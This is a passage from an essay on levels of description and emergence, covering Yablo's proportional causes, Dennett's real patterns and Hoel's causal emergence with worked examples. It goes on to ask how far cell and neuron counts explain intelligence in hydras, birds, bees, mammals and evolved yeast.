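2. Something has P exactly when it has A₁ or A₂ or any other item up to Aₙ.
3. Something has Q exactly when it has B₁ or B₂ or any other item up to Bₙ.
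4. So anything that has P leads to something that has Q.

Fodor accepted that the conclusion follows, but denied that this reduces the law. He thought laws have to connect natural kinds, and a long list joined by "or" isn't a natural kind. Sober disagrees. He says the derivation makes the law feel less mysterious to him, and he points out that familiar laws cover lists too. The law that water at normal pressure boils above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and every higher temperature. Someone could reply that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas shells and cheques work differently. Sober accepts the difference, but sees no reason why it would keep a list out of a law.

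His objection refutes the claim that the economic law doesn't follow from physics. But a physicist who had only the list couldn't extend it to a new form of payment, such as a mobile phone, without first learning from somebody that people were using phones as money. The large-scale description explains why those items are on the list.

Multiple realisability is obvious for arithmetic, since brass gears, transistors and people with pencils can all add, but it is more controversial for mental states. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* proposes a strict standard, on which a difference counts as multiple realisation only if it is incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. By that standard, two people with slightly different nerve cells may not be an example. Critics of language models deny that computer chips can produce understanding, and multiple realisability shows only that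 a difference in materials doesn't settle the question.

### Yablo's proportional causes

In 1992 Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out what didn't. His example was a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. On this view, the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red. "The triangle was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one just as readily, and "the triangle was coloured" is too general, because it wouldn't have pecked at a blue one.

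The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) makes a similar point in *Causal Emergence 2.0* about a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone could predict the reading from the exact state of all the particles in the room. The room's temperature was necessary for the reading, but that exact state wasn't, because many other states would have produced the same number.

Proportionality doesn't always favour the coarser description. If a trainer had rewarded the pigeon only for pecking at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the right cause and "red" would be too general. The right level also depends on what needs explaining. The triangle's redness explains why the pigeon pecked, but not why its beak landed two millimetres left of centre.

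By the same test, "she is a collection of cells" is too coarse to explain how a woman solved an equation, although it sounds detailed because it mentions small parts. A list of all her atoms would include too much, because moving a few water molecules in her liver would not have stopped her from solving it. "She has learned algebra" comes much closer to identifying what made the difference.

A common objection to proportionality is that it can pick out absurd causes. Suppose that the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles its chin. "The triangle was red or someone tickled the pigeon" then fits the pecking better than "the triangle was red", but nobody would call it the cause. A defender could exclude such combinations by insisting on natural properties, as Fodor did, but would then need to say which properties are natural.

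### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a test that doesn't depend on picking out causes. He printed several small pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each picture showed five black bars. He then added random errors to the pictures in different amounts.

Recording the colour of every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. A picture with few errors can be described exactly in fewer bits by giving the bars and then listing the wrong dots. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some exact description of them is shorter than the full record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

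Information theory gives the approximate length of the best description. If each dot has a probability q of being wrong, the errors take on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per dot. The table multiplies this by 900 and ignores the small fixed cost of describing the bars.

| Share of wrong dots | Bits needed to give the errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
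| 50% | 900 |

At 50%, the bars have disappeared and the description saves nothing. At 25%, it still saves some bits, but only with an efficient code. Listing the 225 wrong dots one by one would take more than 2,000 bits, far more than sending the whole picture.

People often don't want an exact copy, and for them the description "bars with 25% noise" is enough. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot using different patterns in the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a more complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones calls noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones does less work for each bet, so he can make more of them. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

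Dennett's most striking example uses Conway's Game of Life. Since its patterns can imitate any computer, one of them could play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10 trillion cells, which would take a screen about three kilometres wide to show if each cell were one millimetre across. Someone who noticed that the pattern was playing chess could predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. This prediction is riskier than the full calculation, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might break the machine. Dennett thinks people take the same kind of risk when they predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

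The chess description saves a huge amount of work, but it isn't a compressed version of the full record, since nobody could recover the trillions of cells from a list of moves. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) criticises Dennett for treating simple high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour, and argues that the practice of data scientists undermines this justification for real patterns. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* adds that a description's length also depends on what it has to reproduce. A particular run of a thousand coin tosses has no short exact description, but "toss a fair coin" briefly describes how such runs behave in general.

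Dennett's examples show that a coarse description can be much more useful than a fine one, but not that it contains any information the fine one lacks. An exact short description contains the same information as the full record in fewer symbols, and an inexact one contains less.

### Effective information in a system with four states

Hoel, working with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, made the stronger claim in 2013. They used a quantity called effective information, which measures how much the present state of a system determines the next one. To calculate it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records what happens next. The effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about the following one:

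effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state chosen)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair choice between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice between n outcomes has log₂ n bits.

In an example system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to one of those three, with a probability of 1/3 each, and state 4 always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, after state 1, 2 or 3, and zero after state 4, so the average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. The effective information of the fine description is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

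If we group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B, the system always goes from A to A and from B to B. If the experimenter sets the system to A half the time and B half the time, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and no uncertainty about it remains once the current state is known, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the fine one, even though the fine one fully determines it. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

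The gain comes from ignoring noise. Choosing state 2 instead of state 3 has no effect on what happens next, and the grouped description leaves out that choice. Grouping can also help in systems without randomness if several states lead to the same next state. A bad grouping makes the description worse. Grouping state 1 with state 4, for example, would mix a noisy state with a stable one.

### The same experiment with different weights

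The experimenter sets the states at different frequencies in the two calculations. For the fine description, the experimenter sets each of the four states a quarter of the time. For the coarse one, the experimenter sets A and B half the time each. Hoel's own *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) explains that setting a group means averaging over the states inside it. Setting A half the time therefore sets states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, while state 4, the only state in B, is set half the time.

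If the experimenter uses the new weights for the fine description too, the next state has an entropy of

3 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + (1/2) × log₂ 2 = 1.79 bits

and the average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 1.58 = 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, the same as for the grouped description. Using the original weights for both also gives a tie. A then comes up three quarters of the time, and the grouped description falls to 0.81 bits.

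| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Fine description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The original comparison was between the top left and bottom right figures. If the weights on the fine states stay the same, the grouped description can never give more information about what happens next than the fine one. This follows from a general theorem, the data-processing inequality, because grouping is a calculation on the fine states and no such calculation can add information.

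The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection, and Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, accept the mathematics. They write that overall effective information shows no gain at the larger scale if states are weighted by how often the system is actually in them, but that other measures of causation do show a gain. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's further criticisms that the theory is about what people can know, not about what exists, and that it has no good reason for weighting all states equally. The choice of grouping can also be ambiguous.

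Hoel reasonably defends the equal weights on the grounds that scientists choose their experiments at the level they are studying. Somebody testing a light switch, for example, turns it on and off equally often, however many atomic arrangements count as "on". But accepting this defence means accepting much of what Dewhurst says. On this reading, the extra 0.19 bits come from choosing a better experiment, which the coarse description suggested. Somebody with the fine description could run the same experiment and get the same bit.

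### Hoel's revision of 2025

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel acknowledges the criticism and replaces effective information with a score that he says doesn't rely on equal weights, although he still recommends them. The score combines two properties. Determinism is high if each state leads reliably to a particular next state. Specificity is high if different states lead to different next states. Both range from 0 to 1, and in one version of the theory

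score = determinism + specificity − 1

For the four-state system with equal weights, the fine description has a determinism of 0.41 and a specificity of 1, for a score of 0.41. With weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, its determinism is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.90, for a score of 0.5. The grouped description scores 0.81 with the first set of weights and 1 with the second. The grouped description now scores higher whichever weights the experimenter uses, as Hoel says it should.

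The grouped description scores exactly twice as high as the fine one because its score has half the divisor. Each score is the number of bits in the table divided by the largest number possible, which is log₂ 4 = 2 for four states and log₂ 2 = 1 for two, and both tables contain the same number of bits. The revised theory therefore measures how little of a description is wasted. This is useful to an engineer who wants to control the system, because it shows that choosing between A and B matters and choosing between 1, 2 and 3 doesn't. The higher score doesn't mean that the grouped description contains information that the fine one lacks.

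The revision also changes the result in other cases. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Under the old theory, the eight-state and two-group descriptions both carry 1 bit, so there is no emergence. The new score rises from 1/3 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups. Hoel also adds up the gains from a series of larger and larger groupings, rather than letting the best scale exclude all the others, as before. Several scales can therefore contribute, including the smallest. He presents this as a gentler answer to Kim's exclusion argument.

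Hoel says that causal emergence vanishes if every small-scale state leads with certainty to its own unique next state. He thinks that few scientific models are like this. Whether the universe is like this depends on unsolved questions in physics. In practice, nobody can search all the possible groupings in a large system, because their number grows too fast with the system's size. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that other researchers' later versions of causal emergence also require the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy, which rules out groupings that score well by discarding almost all the detail.

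*Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues applied the older measure to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. Larger-scale descriptions generally gained more on this measure in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. However, critics object to the measure, and the finding doesn't distinguish a human from a hydra, since both are multicellular.

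### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

The theoretical arguments do not show how much people can learn from a complete low-level record. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had used photographs of the silicon to work out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation of a nearly identical chip could run Atari games and record the state of every transistor at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

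Engineers understand how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, and sends the numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. The unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording therefore knew what a good answer looked like, and could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce it.

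In one test, they imitated studies of brain damage by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of a few hundred others stopped only some of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need while starting up, but a careless researcher might conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

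Other methods gave similarly misleading or shallow results:

- Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, just as some nerve cells respond to brightness. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves. They were side effects of the computation.
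- A statistical method for finding which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. It also missed some real connections and reported a false one.
- A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors found the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes instructions.

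It may still be possible to understand the chip from its wiring, despite these failures. Jonas and Kording used standard methods in a simple way, recorded only the games starting up, and didn't run programs that isolate one operation, such as repeated addition. They suggest such programs would have made the damage experiments more meaningful. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells an older joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about repairing a radio. A biologist collects a hundred radios, removes a part from each and records the noises they make. An engineer traces the parts, draws the circuit diagram and understands the radio. Both have the same low-level facts, but the engineer knows what kinds of circuit to look for.

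### The worm and the fly

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. Biologists have used the map to work out particular circuits. They identified the cells that make the worm back away from a touch on the head, for example, by destroying single cells with a laser. But forty years later, nobody can use the wiring to predict everything the worm will do.

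The worm's map is an incomplete record, so it is weaker evidence than the chip that complete records are hard to read. It shows which cells connect, but not how each cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Jonas and Kording point out that every transistor in their chip follows the same known rule, while each connection between nerve cells has chemical properties that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Nerve cells also influence one another through chemicals that spread beyond the connections. Researchers may be unable to predict some things about the worm because the map leaves out information they need.

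Work on the fruit fly has since shown that a wiring diagram can predict more than the worm's history suggests. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published in 2024, describes a simulation of a fly's central brain with more than 125,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. Each simulated cell adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total, which gradually leaks away, reaches a threshold. The strength of a signal from one cell to another depends on the number of connections between them. Another program had predicted which chemical each cell releases, and that chemical indicates whether the cell excites or quiets its neighbours.

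The researchers then switched on the simulated cells that detect sugar. Without being trained on the fly's behaviour, the model correctly predicted which other cells respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to stick out its proboscis, the tube it eats with. This is good evidence that the arrangement of an animal's parts can be very informative even if nobody understands the whole.

This result doesn't show that the finest possible description is best, though. The simulation leaves out nearly all the chemistry inside the cells and replaces each cell with a short rule. It also covers only some of what flies do. The researchers knew in advance which cells detect sugar and which move the proboscis, and they needed this higher-level knowledge to set up a test and interpret the result.

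### What "uninformative" means for a record nobody can read

Information theory does not measure the work a reader has to do to find what a description implies. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, which determines both primes. By the standard measure, adding that they are 83 and 97 gives zero bits, but most people would still say they had learned something. If the number had 600 digits and both primes were very large, it would still determine them, but no known method would let today's computers find them within a human lifetime.

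A complete record of a human brain would be informative in the sense of information theory, but for now it would be almost useless to someone who wanted to know whether the brain's owner could do long division. That person would learn far more from a coarser description such as "she passed her maths exam", even though it contains much less information. The coarser description would have no such advantage for Broad's archangel, which can do any calculation. A coarse description can tell more than a fine one only to readers whose time and computing power are limited, as everyone's are.

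Better tools can make an unreadable record more useful. The fly simulation did this for part of a wiring diagram, and interpretability researchers are trying to do it for the parameters of language models. No tool could do it for "a collection of cells" or "it multiplies matrices", because neither phrase includes the details of any particular system.

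## How far cell and neuron counts account for animal intelligence

Adding the number of cells slightly improves the description "a collection of cells", because the description then no longer fits both a hydra and a human. If animals with more cells were generally more intelligent, the number would solve most of the problem that the hydra comparison reveals.

### Cells in a hydra and in a human

The usual figure of 100,000 cells covers only the hydra's tube-shaped body. The tentacles add about 29,000, nearly all stinging cells. *Epigenetic Regulation in Hydra* gives about 120,000 for the whole animal. No exact figure is possible, because a hydra grows and shrinks with its food supply. Bode, Berking and colleagues (1973), in *Quantitative Analysis of Cell Types during Growth and Morphogenesis in Hydra*, found that the total also varied with temperature.

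*The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) combined published measurements of about 400 cell types in 60 tissues. Its 70 kg reference man has about 36 trillion cells. About 29 trillion of these are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus, and about 7 trillion are other types. The estimates are rough, since published counts of the same cell type often differ by a factor of two to four and occasionally by a factor of 20.

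36 trillion ÷ 120,000 = 300 million

The numbers in the comparison are sound. A human has about 300 million times as many cells as a hydra, or about 60 million times as many counting only cells with a nucleus.

The total number of cells is a very poor measure of intelligence, though. By the same estimates, a woman has 28 trillion cells and a ten-year-old child 17 trillion. A man has twice as many cells as the child, largely because he has more blood. Hatton and colleagues note that larger animals generally have more cells rather than larger ones. A five-tonne elephant should therefore have about 70 times as many cells as a man, and a 100-tonne whale about 1,400 times as many.

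Most of those cells have nothing to do with thinking, so neuron counts are a fairer test. A hydra has between 500 and 2,000 neurons, according to *A new look at the architecture and dynamics of the Hydra nerve net*, and a human has about 86 billion. But neurons make up roughly 1% of a hydra's cells and only about 0.2% of a human's. Leaving out red blood cells and platelets raises the human share to about 1.2%, close to the hydra's, so humans don't devote an unusual share of their cells to the nervous system.

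### What a hydra does with a thousand neurons

A hydra has no brain. Its neurons form two loose meshes called nerve nets, one spread through the outer layer of the body and one through the inner layer, and the two don't touch. Hydras that have lost their nerve cells stay still and can't catch prey.

Dupre and Yuste (2017), in *Non-overlapping neural networks in Hydra vulgaris*, recorded nearly every neuron in a hydra at once. They bred hydras whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, put each animal between two sheets of glass a tenth of a millimetre apart, and filmed it through a microscope. A hydra is transparent and its neurons are scattered, so few neurons blocked the view of others.

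They expected a simple net. Instead, they found three separate networks running the length of the body, with no neuron belonging to more than one:

- One is active when the hydra shortens itself into a ball, which it did on average every four and a half minutes.
- Another is active when the hydra stretches out in response to light. It fires less often during the contractions.
- The third, in the inner layer, is active when the body narrows.

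A smaller group near the mouth is active when the animal nods. Badhiwala, Primack and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Multiple neuronal networks coordinate Hydra mechanosensory behavior*, that the response to touch relies on at least two networks, one near the mouth and one near the foot.

Recording every neuron in a hydra didn't immediately reveal what each network was for. Seven years after Dupre and Yuste published their recordings, the conference report *Discoveries and innovations in cnidarian biology at Cnidofest 2024* described work by Wataru Yamamoto on how hydras get rid of the water that collects in their gut. About every two hours, a hydra squirts the water out through its mouth and shrinks by 15% within ten seconds. The inner network fires just beforehand, and when Yamamoto destroyed its neurons with a laser, the hydras contracted less often.

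Hydras have a small repertoire of behaviour. They can sting prey, bring it to their mouths, and somersault towards light. Shuting Han of Columbia University wrote a program that sorted films of hydras into ten types of behaviour, as reported in *Hydroidfest 2016*. Hydras also learn in two simple ways. They gradually stop reacting to a harmless stimulus that keeps recurring (habituation), and they react more strongly after certain stimuli (sensitisation). According to *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system*, nobody has yet determined whether they can learn that one event predicts another (associative learning).

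### Learning without a brain

Until recently, many biologists thought that cnidarians, the group that includes hydras, jellyfish and sea anemones, could not learn associations. A 2021 review, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, mentioned a single positive report, in which a sea anemone learned to retract its tentacles in response to a light that preceded an electric shock. Later attempts had not reproduced this result, and the review treated associative learning as having appeared after cnidarians branched off.

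Two experiments published in 2023 changed that. Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues studied a Caribbean box jellyfish about a centimetre across, which hunts among mangrove roots and has to avoid bumping into them. It judges a root's distance partly by how dark the root looks against the water. The researchers put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall, so that the grey stripes looked like distant roots. At first the jellyfish kept swimming into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they kept about 50% further away from it on average and hit it half as often.

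The researchers then tested the jellyfish's eye structures alone. A box jellyfish has four, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. When the researchers showed a detached structure a moving grey bar, it did not produce the signals for a swerve, but it did after they paired the bar with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision. So around 1,000 neurons, about as many as a hydra has, are enough for associative learning.

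In the other experiment, Gaelle Botton-Amiot, Simon Sprecher and colleagues gave starlet sea anemones a flash of light together with a mild electric shock. These anemones later contracted in response to the light alone more often than anemones that had received the light and the shock at separate times. This is close to the old result that nobody had managed to repeat.

The evidence for learning in cnidarians changed after 2021 because Bielecki's team tested a jellyfish on a problem that it faces in ordinary life and could learn to solve. The hydra's lack of demonstrated associative learning may therefore partly reflect the tests used. The worm with 302 neurons, fewer than a hydra, also learns by association, for example to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill. A small number of neurons is therefore a poor reason to rule out associative learning, though these experiments give no evidence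 that 1,000 neurons could support abstract learning such as algebra.

### The human brain as a large primate brain

The best case for explaining animal intelligence by cell and neuron counts comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Older methods relied on counting cells in thin slices of brain, which is hard because some regions are far more crowded than others. She and Roberto Lent avoided this problem by dissolving the tissue. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* describes the procedure. Researchers dissolve a piece of brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, dye them, and shake the liquid until they are evenly spread. They count the nuclei in a few drops and use that count to calculate the total. They then find what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons by using a stain that attaches to most neurons but not to other cells.

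In 2009 her group reported that four men's brains contained 86 billion neurons on average. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language.

She then compared how brain weight increases with neuron count in rodents and primates. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, because larger rodent brains also have larger neurons. Among primates, it weighs only about 11 times as much. At the rodent rate, a brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh roughly 35 kg. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, close to the weight expected for a primate with that many neurons.

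Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. On her account, it stands out because no other primate has nearly as many neurons. She estimates that gorillas have about 30 billion.

If she is right, a large difference in ability can accompany a change mainly in the number of neurons, as long as the basic plan stays the same. But her evidence concerns the number and density of neurons. Human and gorilla brains could follow the same rule and still differ in how their neurons connect, which a count would not detect.

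### Does anyone know that it is 86 billion?

The mathematician Alain Goriely thinks not. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, recalls that published figures ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and that 100 billion later became the standard number with no study behind it. The 2009 figure was a real measurement, but of only four brains, and the counts varied by 8.1 billion (one standard deviation). The 95% confidence interval for the average, a range that allows for so small a sample, is

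86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

or 73 to 99 billion. Another group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The intervals barely meet, and Goriely finds no good explanation for the gap. Differences in sex, age or laboratory practice might be responsible.

The uncertainty in the human neuron count hardly matters when comparing humans with a hydra, because humans have tens of millions of times as many neurons whether the count is 61 or 99 billion. It matters more for finer comparisons, because the two averages differ by 19 billion neurons, which is more than the usual estimate for the entire human cortex.

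The women's brains also show that brain weight and neuron count can be only loosely related within a species. The lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. None of the women had shown signs of mental decline. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies with average counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons for the cortex alone. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others. None of these studies tested whether the people with more neurons had been cleverer.

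### Elephants, whales and the choice of what to count

In 2014, Herculano-Houzel's group counted the neurons in an African elephant's brain and found 257 billion, about three times as many as in a human brain. Almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many as a human's, although it was more than twice as heavy. Herculano-Houzel suggested that the huge cerebellum may help to control the trunk, and that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex.

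A 2014 case report from China gives some independent support for this. A 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness turned out to have been born without a cerebellum, so she must have lacked most of the usual number of neurons. She had been slow to walk and talk, was unsteady on her feet and had a mild intellectual disability, but she was married and had a child. A person who lost an equal share of the cortex would be far worse off. However, her brain had developed without a cerebellum from the start, so the case doesn't show that the cerebellum is unimportant in other people.

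Still, switching from the whole brain to the cortex after seeing the elephant's total means choosing the measure on which humans rank higher. Humans may not rank first even on that measure. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues sampled thin slices, rather than using the soup method, and estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex (the main part of the cortex), twice as many as a human. Herculano-Houzel expects whales to have far fewer, because their closest living relatives are hoofed animals such as pigs and cattle, and her group found few neurons in those animals' highly folded cortex.

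If the pilot whale figure is right, then either ranking animals by cortical neuron count doesn't give the order of intelligence most people expect, or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has been able to show. Researchers can't easily give whales the tests they give apes.

### Small brains with a lot in them

Birds show how misleading brain weight can be. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used the soup method on 28 species in 2016 and found that neurons are packed far more densely in the brains of parrots and songbirds than in those of most mammals. A goldcrest weighs about a ninth as much as a mouse but has more than twice as many neurons in its brain. A raven's brain weighs 14 grams and has about 2.2 billion neurons, more than half of them in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex.

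Ravens support the view that neuron count matters more to intelligence than brain size. They hide food from rivals that might steal it, and in experiments they have chosen a tool that they would need the next day. Their walnut-sized brains seemed too small for this, but researchers found that these brains contain more neurons than their size suggests.

Bees' abilities are harder to explain by neuron count. A honeybee has about a million neurons, less than a thousandth as many as a raven. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues let honeybees into a maze past a coloured sign and rewarded them for choosing the branch with the same colour. Bees that had learned this also chose the matching pattern when the signs had black-and-white stripes, so they hadn't just learned to prefer a colour. Others learned to choose the branch that didn't match. In 2017, Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues trained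 bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water. Some bees learned by watching another bee move the furthest of three balls, then moved the nearest one themselves.

The ability to use the concepts "same" and "different" was once thought to be limited to apes and a few other vertebrates. Bees can use them too, perhaps by a simpler method than an ape's, with a tiny fraction of the neurons.

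The table gives the counts for these animals. The elephant and whale figures rest on very few individuals.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nerve net | Of these, in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 500–2,000 | has none |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | has none |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Human | 61–99 billion | about 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
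| Long-finned pilot whale | no reliable total | about 37 billion |

### The same two tests for 36 species

Ranking animals by anecdotes about ravens and bees is unfair to species that nobody has studied closely. Evan MacLean and dozens of colleagues tried to avoid this in *The evolution of self-control* (2014) by giving the same tests to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly mammals, with a few birds.

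In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal, which can now see the food, has to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the side. In the other test, called A-not-B, the animal finds food several times under the same one of three cups. It then watches the experimenter move the food to another cup, and has to resist going back to the old one.

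Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' scores, better than brain size relative to body size, which many biologists had preferred as a measure. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but those living in larger groups did not.

*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) questions how far the result extends, arguing that only monkeys and apes can hold back in this way. It notes that in MacLean's study the link with brain size was strong among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but absent in other mammals (p = 0.71, a result that chance could easily produce). But the second figure comes from the A-not-B test alone. On the cylinder task and the combined score, MacLean and colleagues also found a link outside the primates. The 2025 paper also reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B test, but it had data for just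 three bird species and one rodent.

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports how often three members of the crow family got the cylinder task right: ravens 100% of the time, jackdaws 97% and New Caledonian crows 92%. Great apes do about as well, though a chimpanzee's brain weighs nearly 400 grams and a jackdaw's around 5. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that brain size still predicted the scores among birds alone.

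Herculano-Houzel has argued that the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium fits the scores better than brain volume does, because crows' brains are densely packed with neurons. This explains part of the mismatch. But chimpanzees still have several times as many of these neurons as ravens, and ravens already get everything right on the cylinder task, so it can't show whether chimpanzees are any better at it.

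It is also doubtful how well the tasks measure intelligence. Psychologists usually define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that neither task requires this. Reaching round a tube only requires holding back a movement. A 2025 review, *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial", but lists much evidence for it. For example, a study of 39 carnivore species found that those with larger brains relative to their body size were better at opening a puzzle box to get food.

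Bears did best in that study, which is hard to explain by neuron counts. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* compared eight carnivore species and found that a brown bear has only about as many neurons in its cortex as a cat, although the bear's cortex is roughly ten times as heavy. The bears' strong paws may have helped them with the box.

### Breeding for more cells

Comparisons between species, such as bears and cats, can't separate the effect of having more cells from the effects of the species' other differences. Experimenters can isolate this effect better by breeding organisms directly for cell number.

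William Ratcliff's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has done this with brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. When one gene is disabled, each new cell stays attached to its mother, and the yeast grows into tiny branching clusters called snowflakes. Every day, the researchers let the clusters sink through liquid and kept the ones that sank fastest, which were the largest. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 600 days and about 3,000 generations.

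In the five populations that lived without oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. Populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, apparently because only cells near the surface of a cluster could get enough of it. Small clusters break apart as their growing cells push against each other. The yeast evolved longer cells, which at first relieved this crowding and later let the branches tangle, so that a cluster held together even when some of its connections snapped. Over the course of the experiment, the clusters went from weaker than gelatine to as tough as wood.

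A cluster of 450,000 yeast cells has nearly four times as many cells as a hydra, but the cluster has no nerves, muscles or mouth, and it can't swim towards light or catch a water flea. Bozdag and colleagues still class the yeast as undifferentiated, meaning that its cells are all of one type. Their experiment ran for 600 days and rewarded only sinking, which favoured clusters with more cells, so it would have been surprising if the yeast had evolved behaviour. Over a much longer time, larger bodies might make specialised cells more useful.

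Biologists have a name for that last idea, the size-complexity rule, which says that larger organisms tend to have more types of cell. A large body has to move food and oxygen to cells deep inside it, and it can afford to let some cells specialise. But the number of types grows slowly. A hydra has 15 to 20 and a human about 400, so 300 million times as many cells go with only about 20 times as many types. If the relation were a simple power law, these two animals would give

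log(400/18) ÷ log(300 million) ≈ 0.16

as its exponent, and ten times as many cells would mean about 45% more types. Two animals can't establish a law, and the number of types depends on how finely biologists divide them. In the hydra, genetic methods have already distinguished 12 kinds of neuron.

Some of the best evidence that extra neurons help comes from guppies that researchers in Sweden bred for large or small brains, because the fish were closely related and lived in the same conditions. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* found that the number of neurons had changed along with brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that large-brained females from these lines were better at learning to tell two symbols from four. The males showed no such difference, and the large-brained fish had smaller guts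 and fewer young. The evidence from guppies also fits the pattern in primates and birds, where more neurons seem to help when they are added to a brain that already works in much the same way.

### What a count leaves out

A newborn baby has roughly as many neurons in its cortex as an adult. The adult can do long division because of changes in how those neurons connect, some from growing up and some from going to school. So the ability used in the hydra comparison develops within a single human life while the number of neurons stays about the same.
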